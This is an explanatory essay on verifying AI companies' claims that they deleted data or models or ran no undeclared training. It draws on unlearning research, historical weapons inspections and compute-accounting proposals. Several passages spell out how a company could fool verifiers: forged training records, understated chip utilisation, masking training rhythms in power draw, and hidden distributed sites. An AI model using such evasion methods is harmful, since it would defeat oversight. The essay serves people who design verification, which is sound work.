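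*Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a company can cheat even on more demanding checks. It describes training procedures that let a model retain information from data it was supposed to forget, yet still pass tests based on planted data and tests in which the verifier reruns the company's recorded training steps. Failing such a test is therefore good evidence that the model retains the data's influence, but passing is good evidence of deletion only if the company did not prepare for the test.

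### Why the weights cannot settle the matter

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even full access to a model's weights would not let a verifier confirm that a given person's data had been removed, because a company could arrive at the same weights with or without that data.

Each training step changes a model's weights by the average of the changes computed for the examples in the batch. In a model with a single weight, one batch might contain Anna's photograph, which would raise the weight by 3 on its own, and another photograph that would raise it by 1, for an average of 2. A different batch, without Anna's photograph, might contain two photographs that would each raise the weight by 2. Both batches change the weight by the same amount, so nobody can tell from the result which one the company used.

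A real model has millions or billions of weights, so an exact match on all of them is much harder to find. Thudi and colleagues searched for substitute batches that came close, and used them to write a false training record that led to nearly the same model without the data in question. A verifier who reran the record would have to allow for small numerical differences between computers, and so might accept it. Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning makes sense only as a claim about the process that produced the weights, so an auditor has to examine that process.

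Baluta and colleagues (2023) disputed part of this in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They worked out conditions under which no other batch from the dataset could produce exactly the same training step, and every saved step they tested met them. They also showed that small errors grow during training and can noticeably change the final model. If they are right, a verifier who insists on an exact match can catch many false records that a more tolerant one would accept.

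This weakens the claim that forging a record is easy, but auditing the weights alone is still not enough, because the verifier also needs the saved steps, the dataset and hardware that reproduces the arithmetic exactly. The chips in a large training run may add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. Companies can force a fixed order, which usually slows the run somewhat, but they have to decide this before the run.

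The company could also prove each step of the process as it carries it out. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer et al., 2022) proposed that a company publish a cryptographic commitment to its training data, a short code that it can't later match to a different dataset. After a deletion request, the company would prove that it had trained the new model on a committed dataset without the deleted item. The verifier could check the proof without seeing anyone else's data. The method was demonstrated on small models, and producing such proofs for a large one would take far more computation than training it.

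A company could avoid most of that cost by retraining from scratch under observation. An auditor would check that the photographs are missing from the new training set, watch the run and record a hash of the finished weights. This would be expensive for a leading AI model but feasible for many face recognition systems. The observed retraining would give customers good reason to believe that the model with that hash never learned from the deleted photographs. The company could still have a copy of the old model, and the auditor would have to go back to the storage bills, the backups and the people who knew where the copies went to find it.

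## How inspectors checked that weapons programmes had ended

Weapons inspectors have long experience of looking for what a state may have kept after renouncing a weapon. Four cases are especially useful because outsiders later learned much of what had happened. South Africa said it had dismantled its nuclear weapons, and apparently it had. Iraq destroyed nearly all its chemical and biological weapons but could not prove it. The Soviet Union joined a ban on biological weapons while secretly expanding its programme. Syria declared only part of its chemical arsenal.

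### What inspectors work with

An inspection usually starts from a baseline declaration, in which the government lists what it had. Inspectors then use material accounting to check whether the list adds up. Suppose a government says it made 1,000 kilograms of nerve agent, and inspectors can confirm that it used 300 and destroyed 600. The remaining 100 kilograms may be hidden, or someone may have kept poor records.

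To check that a weapons programme has ended, inspectors visit sites, including some the government did not list. They interview staff separately and compare their accounts. They also take environmental samples, because weapons work leaves residue that is hard to remove completely. A speck of uranium dust on a cotton cloth can show how far a plant enriched its uranium, and nerve agents break down into recognisable chemicals.

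Between visits, seals and cameras can show whether anyone has moved the material. Short notice limits what a government can hide before inspectors arrive. Under the wider rights that the IAEA introduced in 1997, its inspectors can generally demand access to a location with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site.

These methods work best together. If a retired engineer remembers filling 50 bombs and the declaration lists 40, inspectors can look for the order for the casings, then try to find out where the other ten bombs went.

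### South Africa's missing uranium

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. It is the only country to have produced such weapons and then given them up voluntarily, according to SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm. It dismantled them in secret, before any inspector officially knew they existed.

When South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, it declared hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium but did not mention the weapons. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in March 1993 and invited the IAEA to check that they were gone. By then the government had destroyed most of the documents on the weapons' design and construction.

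Inspectors could not watch South Africa dismantle its nuclear weapons, but they could trace the uranium used in them. Each weapon had contained roughly 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Records of transfers between the state's nuclear corporation and its arms manufacturer showed how much had gone into weapons and how much had come back as metal. If all of it had come back, South Africa could not have kept a finished weapon made from that stock.

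It could still have produced more uranium than it declared. To test this, the IAEA had to reconstruct the output of a pilot enrichment plant that had closed in 1990. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of waste. The uranium-235, the type that bombs need, has to end up somewhere:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

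An error of 0.025 percentage points in measuring an enrichment plant's waste could hide as much uranium-235 as the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Suppose the plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If the waste is 0.40% uranium-235, it holds about 399 kilograms, so the product should hold the other 312. But if the waste is really 0.375%, it holds 25 kilograms less, and the plant could have put that amount into undeclared product. The IAEA's threshold for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

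The real plant's output was harder to reconstruct than in this example. It had run unevenly for years, and a chemical reaction inside the equipment had shut it down in 1979. The IAEA's early calculations did not balance, so inspectors went through the plant's old operating records to work out what it had made and when.

South Africa also gave the inspectors unusually good access, letting them go almost anywhere they asked, including to sites that had nothing to do with its declared nuclear material. Teams worked there between April and August 1993 and received thousands of pages of documents, according to South African History Online. They also watched workers make two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. PNNL, an American national laboratory, later published an interview with Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors. The interviewers recalled wanting assurance that South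 Africa had dismantled the programme and that its declaration was complete.

By September 1993 the IAEA had concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount. This finding allowed for measurement error, so inspectors had not necessarily accounted for every kilogram. The agency was still checking whether the declaration of low-enriched uranium was complete, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. In August 1994 it confirmed that it had verified the dismantling of the six weapons and the partial seventh. By 2011, nearly two decades after the disclosure, the IAEA was including South Africa among the states for which it vouched that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

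South Africa destroyed evidence of its nuclear weapons programme, but its production records survived, and these were more useful than weapon designs for judging whether its account was complete. Its chemical and biological weapons programmes had no comparable international inspection, so its openness about nuclear weapons is weak evidence of how thoroughly it ended the other two programmes.

### How Iraq destroyed its own proof

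After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to destroy them under supervision. Iraq declared some of them, but in the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of the rest, with no inspectors present and few usable records.

Iraq admitted in 1992 that it had destroyed missiles and chemical weapons in secret, but it still denied ever producing biological weapons. Inspectors got Iraq to drop that denial partly by using suppliers' records, which showed that it had imported tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. In August it also admitted having put them into weapons, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Kamel told inspectors that the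 weapons no longer existed.

The inspectors had good reason not to take anyone's word that the weapons programmes had ended. They had caught Iraq in several false declarations, and each one made later declarations harder to believe, even if they were true.

How much inspectors could confirm depended on what was left after the weapons were destroyed. The Soviet Union had supplied Iraq with 819 Scud missiles, and inspectors eventually accounted for all but two, using launch records and the remains of destroyed missiles. Iraq also said it had destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents. Inspectors dug up fragments at the destruction site and by 2003 had accounted for 128 of the bombs.

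Anthrax was much harder to verify. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres, treated it with chemicals and poured it onto the ground. No supplier had a record of the quantity, and the bacteria left nothing to count. In early 2003 Iraq proposed testing the soil to estimate how much it had dumped. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, replied that the results would still be open to interpretation. The tests might show that Iraq had poured anthrax there, but not that it had poured out everything it made.

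The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country with access to captured officials and documents, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. It also found no sign that Iraq still had biological weapons. American troops later found about 5,000 old chemical shells, bombs and warheads, mostly corroded leftovers from before 1991. So Iraq could not have given a complete list of its weapons, even though it no longer had a usable stockpile.

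An honest party can destroy the evidence that it kept its promise. After Iraq burned, buried or poured away its weapons without witnesses, inspectors could not tell from an empty warehouse whether it had told the truth or moved the weapons. Iraq could have supported its claim far better by first letting inspectors count the weapons, record their serial numbers and take samples. A company that wipes its servers the night before an audit creates the same problem. It may have done what it promised, but it has removed the best evidence of what the servers contained.

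### The Soviet programme and its defectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's sponsors, but around the time it signed, it was setting up Biopreparat, an organisation that hid weapons work behind civilian research and drug production. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

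In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected otherwise, but they could not prove it without access. Scientists who investigated there in the 1990s found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The first detailed account of Biopreparat came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. He could explain what its laboratories were for, which satellite photographs could not show. British and American leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, to allow visits.

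An Anglo-American team went to four sites in January 1991. The hosts had had time to prepare. They kept the visitors out of some rooms and answered questions evasively. Still, the visitors saw equipment for testing how germs spread through the air, which was hard to explain as vaccine research. At one site, a laboratory worker told the British inspector David Kelly that staff were working with smallpox, which contradicted the official account.

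A Soviet team made a return visit to the United States that December. One member, Biopreparat's deputy head Kanatjan Alibekov, had believed that the Americans also had a secret programme. He later said that the disused buildings he saw persuaded him that they did not. His government still wanted a report accusing the United States. Alibekov emigrated there in 1992, became known as Ken Alibek, and described the Soviet programme in far more detail than Pasechnik had.

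In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange further visits, starting with non-military sites. Russian inspectors visited sites including a wartime germ-weapons plant in Indiana, which the drug company Pfizer had bought and used to make antibiotics. They treated its history and equipment as suspicious. When the visits stopped in the mid-1990s, Russia had still not opened its military biological laboratories, the sites the Western governments most wanted to see.

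The exchange failed partly because each visit produced new disputes and the three governments had no neutral inspectorate to settle them. It also lacked an agreed baseline because Russia never gave a full account of what the Soviet Union had made, so visitors could not tell how much of the programme they had seen. Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

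### What Syria left off its list

Until 2013, Syria denied having chemical weapons. That August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under pressure from the United States and Russia, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, supervised the removal of all the declared chemicals by September 2014. They also verified the destruction of every production facility Syria had declared.

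The OPCW formed a team to check whether Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete, and the team found gaps and contradictions. If inspectors had checked only whether the declaration was correct, they could have closed the case. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, according to Global Issues' *Post-Assad Syria faces critical test over eliminating chemical weapons* (2025). By May 2026, inspectors had resolved seven of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

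Inspectors formally had the right to go anywhere in Syria immediately, but the government refused entry to one of the team's lead experts and to the investigators identifying who had carried out chemical attacks. Between 2018 and 2023 the OPCW cut its presence and spending in Syria by more than 80%, because it could do so little there.

The strongest evidence against Syria's declaration came from chemical attacks, nine of which investigators had attributed to its armed forces. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024), the organisation's head said, "Chemical weapons can only be used if they are possessed." Together with the unresolved gaps in the declaration, the attacks implied that Syria had not declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons. Similarly, a company that sold a product it claimed to have abandoned would reveal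 that it still had the technology, but this kind of evidence would not expose a company that kept the technology unused.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved. By May 2026 inspectors had visited over 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts several times. Samples from decaying, buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. The authorities also handed over documents, including 34 sealed boxes in January 2026, and the OPCW began a complete inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions (OPCW, 2026), in effect the baseline that Assad's government should have provided in 2013.

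In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the bombs matched those used in two attacks in 2017 and that the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and in August inspectors verified their destruction. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that this was the first time since 2014 that inspectors had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. In early November inspectors identified what they believed was more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

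Russia, Assad's former ally, disputed the conclusions. Its delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame without adequate investigation, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In September Russia's ambassador again expressed "reasonable doubts", as quoted in The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). The new government gains from exposing the old one, so inspectors should check the documents it supplies. But the evidence also includes the bombs themselves and laboratory analysis of the barrels, and the concerns about the declaration are ten years older than the new government.

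Even a cooperative government may not be able to complete the list. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said he didn't expect "a 100-percent accurate declaration" (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Israel had bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, which may have destroyed evidence along with weapons. Later, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the Syrian authorities had reported them to inspectors. Fighting in the region also forced inspectors to leave the country for several weeks in spring 2026.

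The breakthrough came much more from a change of government than from better instruments. New leaders had no reason to protect their predecessors' secret and could tell former staff to talk. A company may go through a similar change when a rival buys it, its founder leaves or it goes bankrupt, and a verifier should be ready to ask old questions again then.

### Inspecting a private chemical plant

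Chemical inspectors also have long experience inspecting companies. Many ordinary products share ingredients with chemical weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes but can also be used to make mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires governments to declare commercial plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities, and to let the OPCW inspect them. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections in a typical year, out of several thousand eligible plants.

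The convention sorts chemicals by the danger they pose. Thiodiglycol belongs to the second of its three lists, or schedules. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a plant that handles such chemicals and normally stay no longer than 96 hours. They check that the plant's activity matches its declaration, that it isn't making the more dangerous chemicals on the first list, and that nobody is diverting its declared chemicals to weapons. They can ask how much thiodiglycol arrived, how much went into ink and how much is in the tanks, without learning everything the company knows about making ink.

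The plant can protect confidential information through managed access. Staff may cover equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection, log off computers and put away sensitive papers. If inspectors need a photograph, someone from the host side takes it. If direct access would reveal a trade secret, the plant may propose another way to answer the inspectors' question, such as letting them see part of a room or choose a few buildings at random.

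Sampling provides the neatest protection for a company's confidential information. Inspectors can bring a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates a sample into its ingredients and identifies them. Its software can compare the results with a library of relevant chemicals and display only the matches, so inspectors learn whether the sample contains a forbidden substance without getting a complete list of the product's ingredients.

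The company deals with the OPCW through its government, which is responsible for arranging access for inspectors. In the United States, officials can ask a court for a warrant if a plant's owner refuses. The convention also lets one state demand a challenge inspection of any site in another, with as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. No state has ever demanded one, and routine inspections are much better at checking declared plants than at finding hidden ones.

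A similar arrangement could help with AI. A verifier might run an agreed program on a company's servers that searches for a renounced model or dataset and reports only whether it found a match. Both sides would have to inspect the program first, the company to check that it wouldn't copy secrets and the verifier to check that the company couldn't alter its result. But the program would find only what it was designed to detect. Unlike a chemical, which has a fixed structure, a model can keep its abilities even if engineers slightly change every number in it.

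### Weapons makers that said they had stopped

No inspectorate visits arms manufacturers to check that they have stopped making legal weapons, so investors and campaigners have to rely on other evidence. The cases of two companies that gave up cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, show how this works.

Singapore Technologies Engineering announced in November 2015 that it no longer designed, produced or sold cluster munitions or anti-personnel mines. In August 2016 the American company Textron told investors that it would stop producing its Sensor Fuzed Weapon. It said that the US government and Congress had to approve foreign sales, and that this approval had become difficult to obtain.

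Textron's explanation made its announcement more credible. The company had a commercial reason to stop, apart from any wish to improve its reputation, and it made the statement in a securities filing, where lying could bring legal penalties. Restarting in secret would also have been difficult, because the weapons were large and needed a production line and government customers. Ending production did not affect the weapons Textron had already sold.

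Norway's government pension fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2002 over mines, and Textron at the end of 2008 over cluster munitions. The fund's Council on Ethics recommends such exclusions after studying public information and writing to the company, which can comment on a draft. When the two companies stopped making these weapons, the guidelines also required the Council to review whether the grounds for an exclusion still existed, and allowed it to recommend ending one. The Council had no right to enter factories, so it relied heavily on the company's confirmation that it had stopped and on whether public information contradicted this.

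The *Cluster Munition Monitor*, an annual survey by a coalition of campaign groups, applies a stricter test to countries. Its researchers reported both companies' announcements but kept the United States and Singapore on their list of producers for years afterwards. Neither government had promised never to produce cluster munitions again, and another company could take over the work.

An investor can reasonably accept that Textron has stopped making cluster munitions, but Textron's decision does not show that the United States has given up the capability. The same problem arises with an AI company's pledge if a subsidiary, a partner or a buyer of its technology could continue the work.

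### What carries over to software

Much of the inspectors' method would work at a software company, but some of it depends on physical properties that data lacks:

| Method | What a verifier could use | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline declaration | A list of models, datasets and known copies | Few suppliers or customers have records to compare it with |
| Material accounting | Counts of chips and electricity | Copying a file uses up nothing that anyone could miss |
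| Site access | Visits to offices and data centres | A copy may be on a drive at someone's home |
| Interviews | Separate questioning of engineers and managers | A small team may know about the copy and keep quiet |
| Environmental samples | Traces in logs, backups and later models | Chips keep no lasting residue of past calculations |
| Continuing monitoring | Meters and access logs | A stored copy does nothing for a meter to record |
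| Short notice | Less time to move machines or prepare staff | Files can leave the building in minutes |

Of the inspectors' methods, material accounting loses the most value when applied to an AI company, because the company can copy a model as often as it likes, whereas South Africa could not put the same kilogram of uranium into two weapons.

Short notice also helps less with a model than with a uranium plant. The 140-gigabyte model in the earlier solid-state drive example would take about two minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Two hours' warning, which leaves very little time to clean a plant, is therefore more than enough to move the file. The verifier would need records of outgoing traffic from before the warning, preferably from a network provider the company doesn't control.

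A software company that repeated Iraq's mistake would also find it harder to repair. Inspectors in Iraq recovered bomb fragments twelve years after the destruction, but data can't be recovered from a properly overwritten drive. A company that wants others to believe it has deleted its files should bring in the verifier before it deletes anything, agree on the inventory, and keep the hashes and transfer records afterwards. It doesn't need to keep the dangerous files.

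Software is also harder for outsiders to observe from a distance. States can use satellites and intelligence to watch each other build power stations and data centres without permission. But Harack and colleagues point out that these methods don't reliably reveal what calculations a state is running, so a verifier usually needs the other side's cooperation. In the Soviet case, too, outsiders could see the buildings for years before any of them could say with confidence what happened inside.

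Companies are easier to inspect than states in one respect, because they have no sovereign immunity in their own country. The Security Council could impose inspections on Iraq only because Iraq had lost a war, and even then Iraq obstructed them. With sufficient legal grounds, a court can authorise a search of a company, order it to preserve its emails and make its managers testify under oath. Britain's privacy regulator used search warrants to seize Cambridge Analytica's servers, which OPCW inspectors could never have done to Assad's government. But a warrant normally applies only in the country that issued it, and a company may store copies of its files in several countries.

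Inspection agreements can also penalise refusal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests defining non-cooperation as a violation in itself, so a company that had signed such an agreement would breach it as soon as it locked out the inspectors. The verifier would still not know whether the company had kept the model, but the company would need chips to keep running it or to train a successor, and chips are AI's closest equivalent to a scarce weapons material.

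## Accounting for computing power to show that no training run took place

Compute accounting compares all the work a set of chips could have done with all the work the company declares. A chip can do only so many operations in a second, and operations used for one job can't be used for another. The verifier therefore has a fixed total to check against, which it lacks when looking for deleted files. If a company can show how it used nearly all its chips' working time, too little remains for a large secret training run. Inspectors in South Africa used a similar method when they matched the uranium entering a plant with the uranium leaving it.

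### How records of work add up to a negative claim

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could produce such an account without giving away its secrets. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second device, a "guarantee processor", and everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through that device. The guarantee processor would sign a receipt for each piece of work, recording what data the chip processed, how, and with how many operations.

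Guarantee processors can combine these receipts. Suppose three chips contributed 2, 3 and 5 units of computing to a model. Their processors could merge the receipts into one for 10 units, then replace it with a signed statement that the model used fewer than 12 units, which is all the verifier would see.

To show that no forbidden run took place, a company needs receipts for everything its chips did, because each receipt only describes something that did happen. It has to show that none of the jobs contributed to a forbidden run, and that the jobs and idle time together account for the chips' full capacity. The guarantee processor could confirm the idle time. Without that confirmation, a company could explain any missing hours by saying that the chips were switched off.

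A good record of one training run can't show on its own that no other run took place. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that runs a customer's training job, computes hashes of the data and the finished model, and signs the result. Anyone can later check that nobody has altered the record. But the platform records only the jobs that people submit to it, so a company could train a second model on other machines and its signed records would still be accurate. To rule out a second run, the verifier would also need to know about every chip the company could use and what each one had been used for.

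### How much a small gap can hide

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the same as an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of their peak speed, a figure known as utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the company can account for 95% of about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of computing, the unexplained 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is enough to hide the training of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models. It is too little to hide a training run that reaches the 10²⁶ threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

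The required precision also depends on how long the account runs:

| Period | Total computing | An unexplained 5% | Gap that could hide a 10²⁵ run | Gap that could hide a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.2% | 32% |
| One year | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.8% | 8% |

A company can pause a training run, save the weights and continue months later. A verifier who approves each quarter separately could therefore miss a run spread over several quarters, each with only a small amount of unexplained computing power. It is safer to keep a running total of the unexplained amount across quarters.

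A company could also hide work by understating its chips' utilisation. If it reports an average of 35% when the true average was 40%, its declared jobs will seem to fill all the available time. The difference is 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the 5% gap. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, real utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the engineering. The paper suggests, among other things, assuming that every declared job ran about as efficiently as such a job can, and treating any additional chip-hours as unexplained. An honest company with inefficient software would fail this test, so the verifier might have to help it improve the software.

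### Finding all the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) combines three measures that many later proposals build on. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, companies would keep records of where those weights came from, and governments would monitor chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. The first two measures depend on the third, because snapshots from tracked chips don't show what untracked chips were used for.

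Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. After counting the chips at declared sites, inspectors could install cameras to check that they stay there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and suggests that people who buy only a few might be exempt. Chips sold before tracking began are harder to account for, because someone has to find out where they are now.

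A verifier checking a single company could start with the manufacturer's sales records, which list the chips the company bought but not those it rents. The 5% gap in the example equals 5,000 chips running for 90 days, or 10.8 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $22 million. An auditor would probably notice a bill of that size in the company's accounts, but might not if a partner or an unlisted subsidiary paid it.

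Cloud providers know who rented their machines and for how long. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that both the owners and the users of large amounts of computing power make declarations, which a verifier could compare. But a provider's records may not show what a customer did with the machines. A company can also rent from providers in many countries, so a verifier can't confirm that its list of chips is complete unless those providers cooperate too.

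The company could also build a data centre without declaring it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100 chips draw about 26 kilowatts, including their servers and cooling. At that rate, the 5,000 chips for this run would draw about 8 megawatts. Parshall says satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, so the site might narrowly escape notice.

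Splitting the chips between many small sites would make each site harder to see from above. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites occasionally exchange what they have learned. But even a 16-chip site uses as much electricity as about 20 American homes, day and night. Most businesses use much less at night, so Parshall argues that a power company could easily identify a site with its own meter. Utilities have already found hidden loads of about this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its meters recorded, located cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

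A small site behind a factory's meter is harder to find, because the factory's electricity use can mask it. Parshall calculates how many places inspectors would have to visit to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network. In many scenarios the number is similar to the roughly 30,000 inspections that the US workplace safety agency carries out each year. That workload is plausible for a government enforcing a national rule, but not for an auditor checking one company's promise. The estimate also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity.

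Using many sites creates a different risk for the company, because a verifier has more chances to find one. The run in the example would need at least 313 sites with 16 chips each. If a verifier had an independent 1% chance of finding each site, it would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that finding one site could yield evidence that exposes the others. It also describes purchasing records as a good way to find such networks, since the hardware for a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost billions of dollars. With some newer training methods, a run can continue after losing several sites, so the paper recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits.

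### Telling training from other work

Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it has to find out what the company uses them for. The company may use many of them for inference, which means running finished models, for example to answer customers' questions. It can reasonably keep doing this after promising to stop training.

During training, power use often rises and falls about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could pick up this pattern. With a false alarm rate of 1%, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide.

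They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked well. An operator who drastically varied the amount of work in each cycle could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, hiding training this way also took 93% to 267% more computing to get the same result. These figures are encouraging, but the power readings came from a simulation, not a real data centre. The method would also flag other machinery with a similar rhythm.

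A sensor closer to the chip can pick up more detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns the pattern of current that an AI chip draws during declared work. It then flagged nearly all the undeclared training. But it failed when the recording it learned from already contained some training, because it then treated training as normal. In one test, training in 7% of the recording was enough to hide further training of the same kind. The verifier can guard against this by running a known training job and checking that the monitor flags it.

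It is much harder to work out how many operations the chips performed. The energy cost of an operation depends on things the company controls, such as the chip's voltage and how many digits it uses for each number. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how a company could exploit this. It would do its declared work as cheaply as possible, claim that the work had been expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. In simplified form, the limit set by energy is

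hidden operations ≤ [(a − b) × declared operations + c] / d

Here a and b are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, c is the uncertainty about the energy used by things like fans, and d is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The chips' spare time sets a second limit.

On Nvidia A100 chips, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to fool the meter could hide at least 41%. When the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions, and the company accepted further restrictions, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to the 100,000 chips in the example, it would be about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the EU threshold. Verifiers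 therefore need to combine a power meter with other evidence.

Another option is to make large training runs impractical on chips that the company says it uses only for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to customers, which are small amounts of text, but would be impractical for the huge updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any of the company's code. The limit would have to be strict, since Parshall found that a cap of 25 gigabits per second did little to hinder training except across the smallest sites. Each group could still train a smaller model by itself, using up to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days.

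Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. In some kinds of training, a model spends much of its time generating answers for a grader to score, which looks much like serving customers. Scher and Thiergart focus on the initial training of large models, but warn that verifiers may eventually have to cover inference and later stages of training too.

### Signed records from chips and networks

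Records made by the chips could settle many of these questions. Some AI chips can already sign statements, called attestations, about the software they are running. Such a chip contains a secret key and starts only with approved system software. If that software logs each job and signs the log with the key, the verifier can tell whether anyone changed the log afterwards.

The log can be trusted only if the chip is secure. Someone who extracts the key can sign false records, and someone who finds a flaw in the software may be able to run jobs without logging them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says attackers could probably break the current security features. It cites Intel's report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related technology from Intel and AMD in 2024.

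The verifier could instead attach its own devices to the network cables to sample the traffic between machines and compare it with what the declared jobs should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway for a whole cluster that would capture the traffic in a way both sides could trust, but the design is only schematic so far. A device at the edge of a cluster also would not record what the chips inside send each other. Recording all of that would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment next to the chips.

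Even complete records could miss computing done elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues point out that a company might bring in the results of earlier work by disguising them as training data. For example, it could train a model most of the way on undeclared chips, then load the weights into the declared cluster and record only the final stage. They consider this problem open but probably solvable.

### Re-running parts of the declared work

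The verifier also needs to check that the declared jobs took place. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) credits this work with the idea that a developer should be able to prove that a particular training process happened, instead of just publishing a hash of the finished model.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records the data and settings it used between them. The verifier chooses some of the intervals. For each one, it loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the training on the same data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

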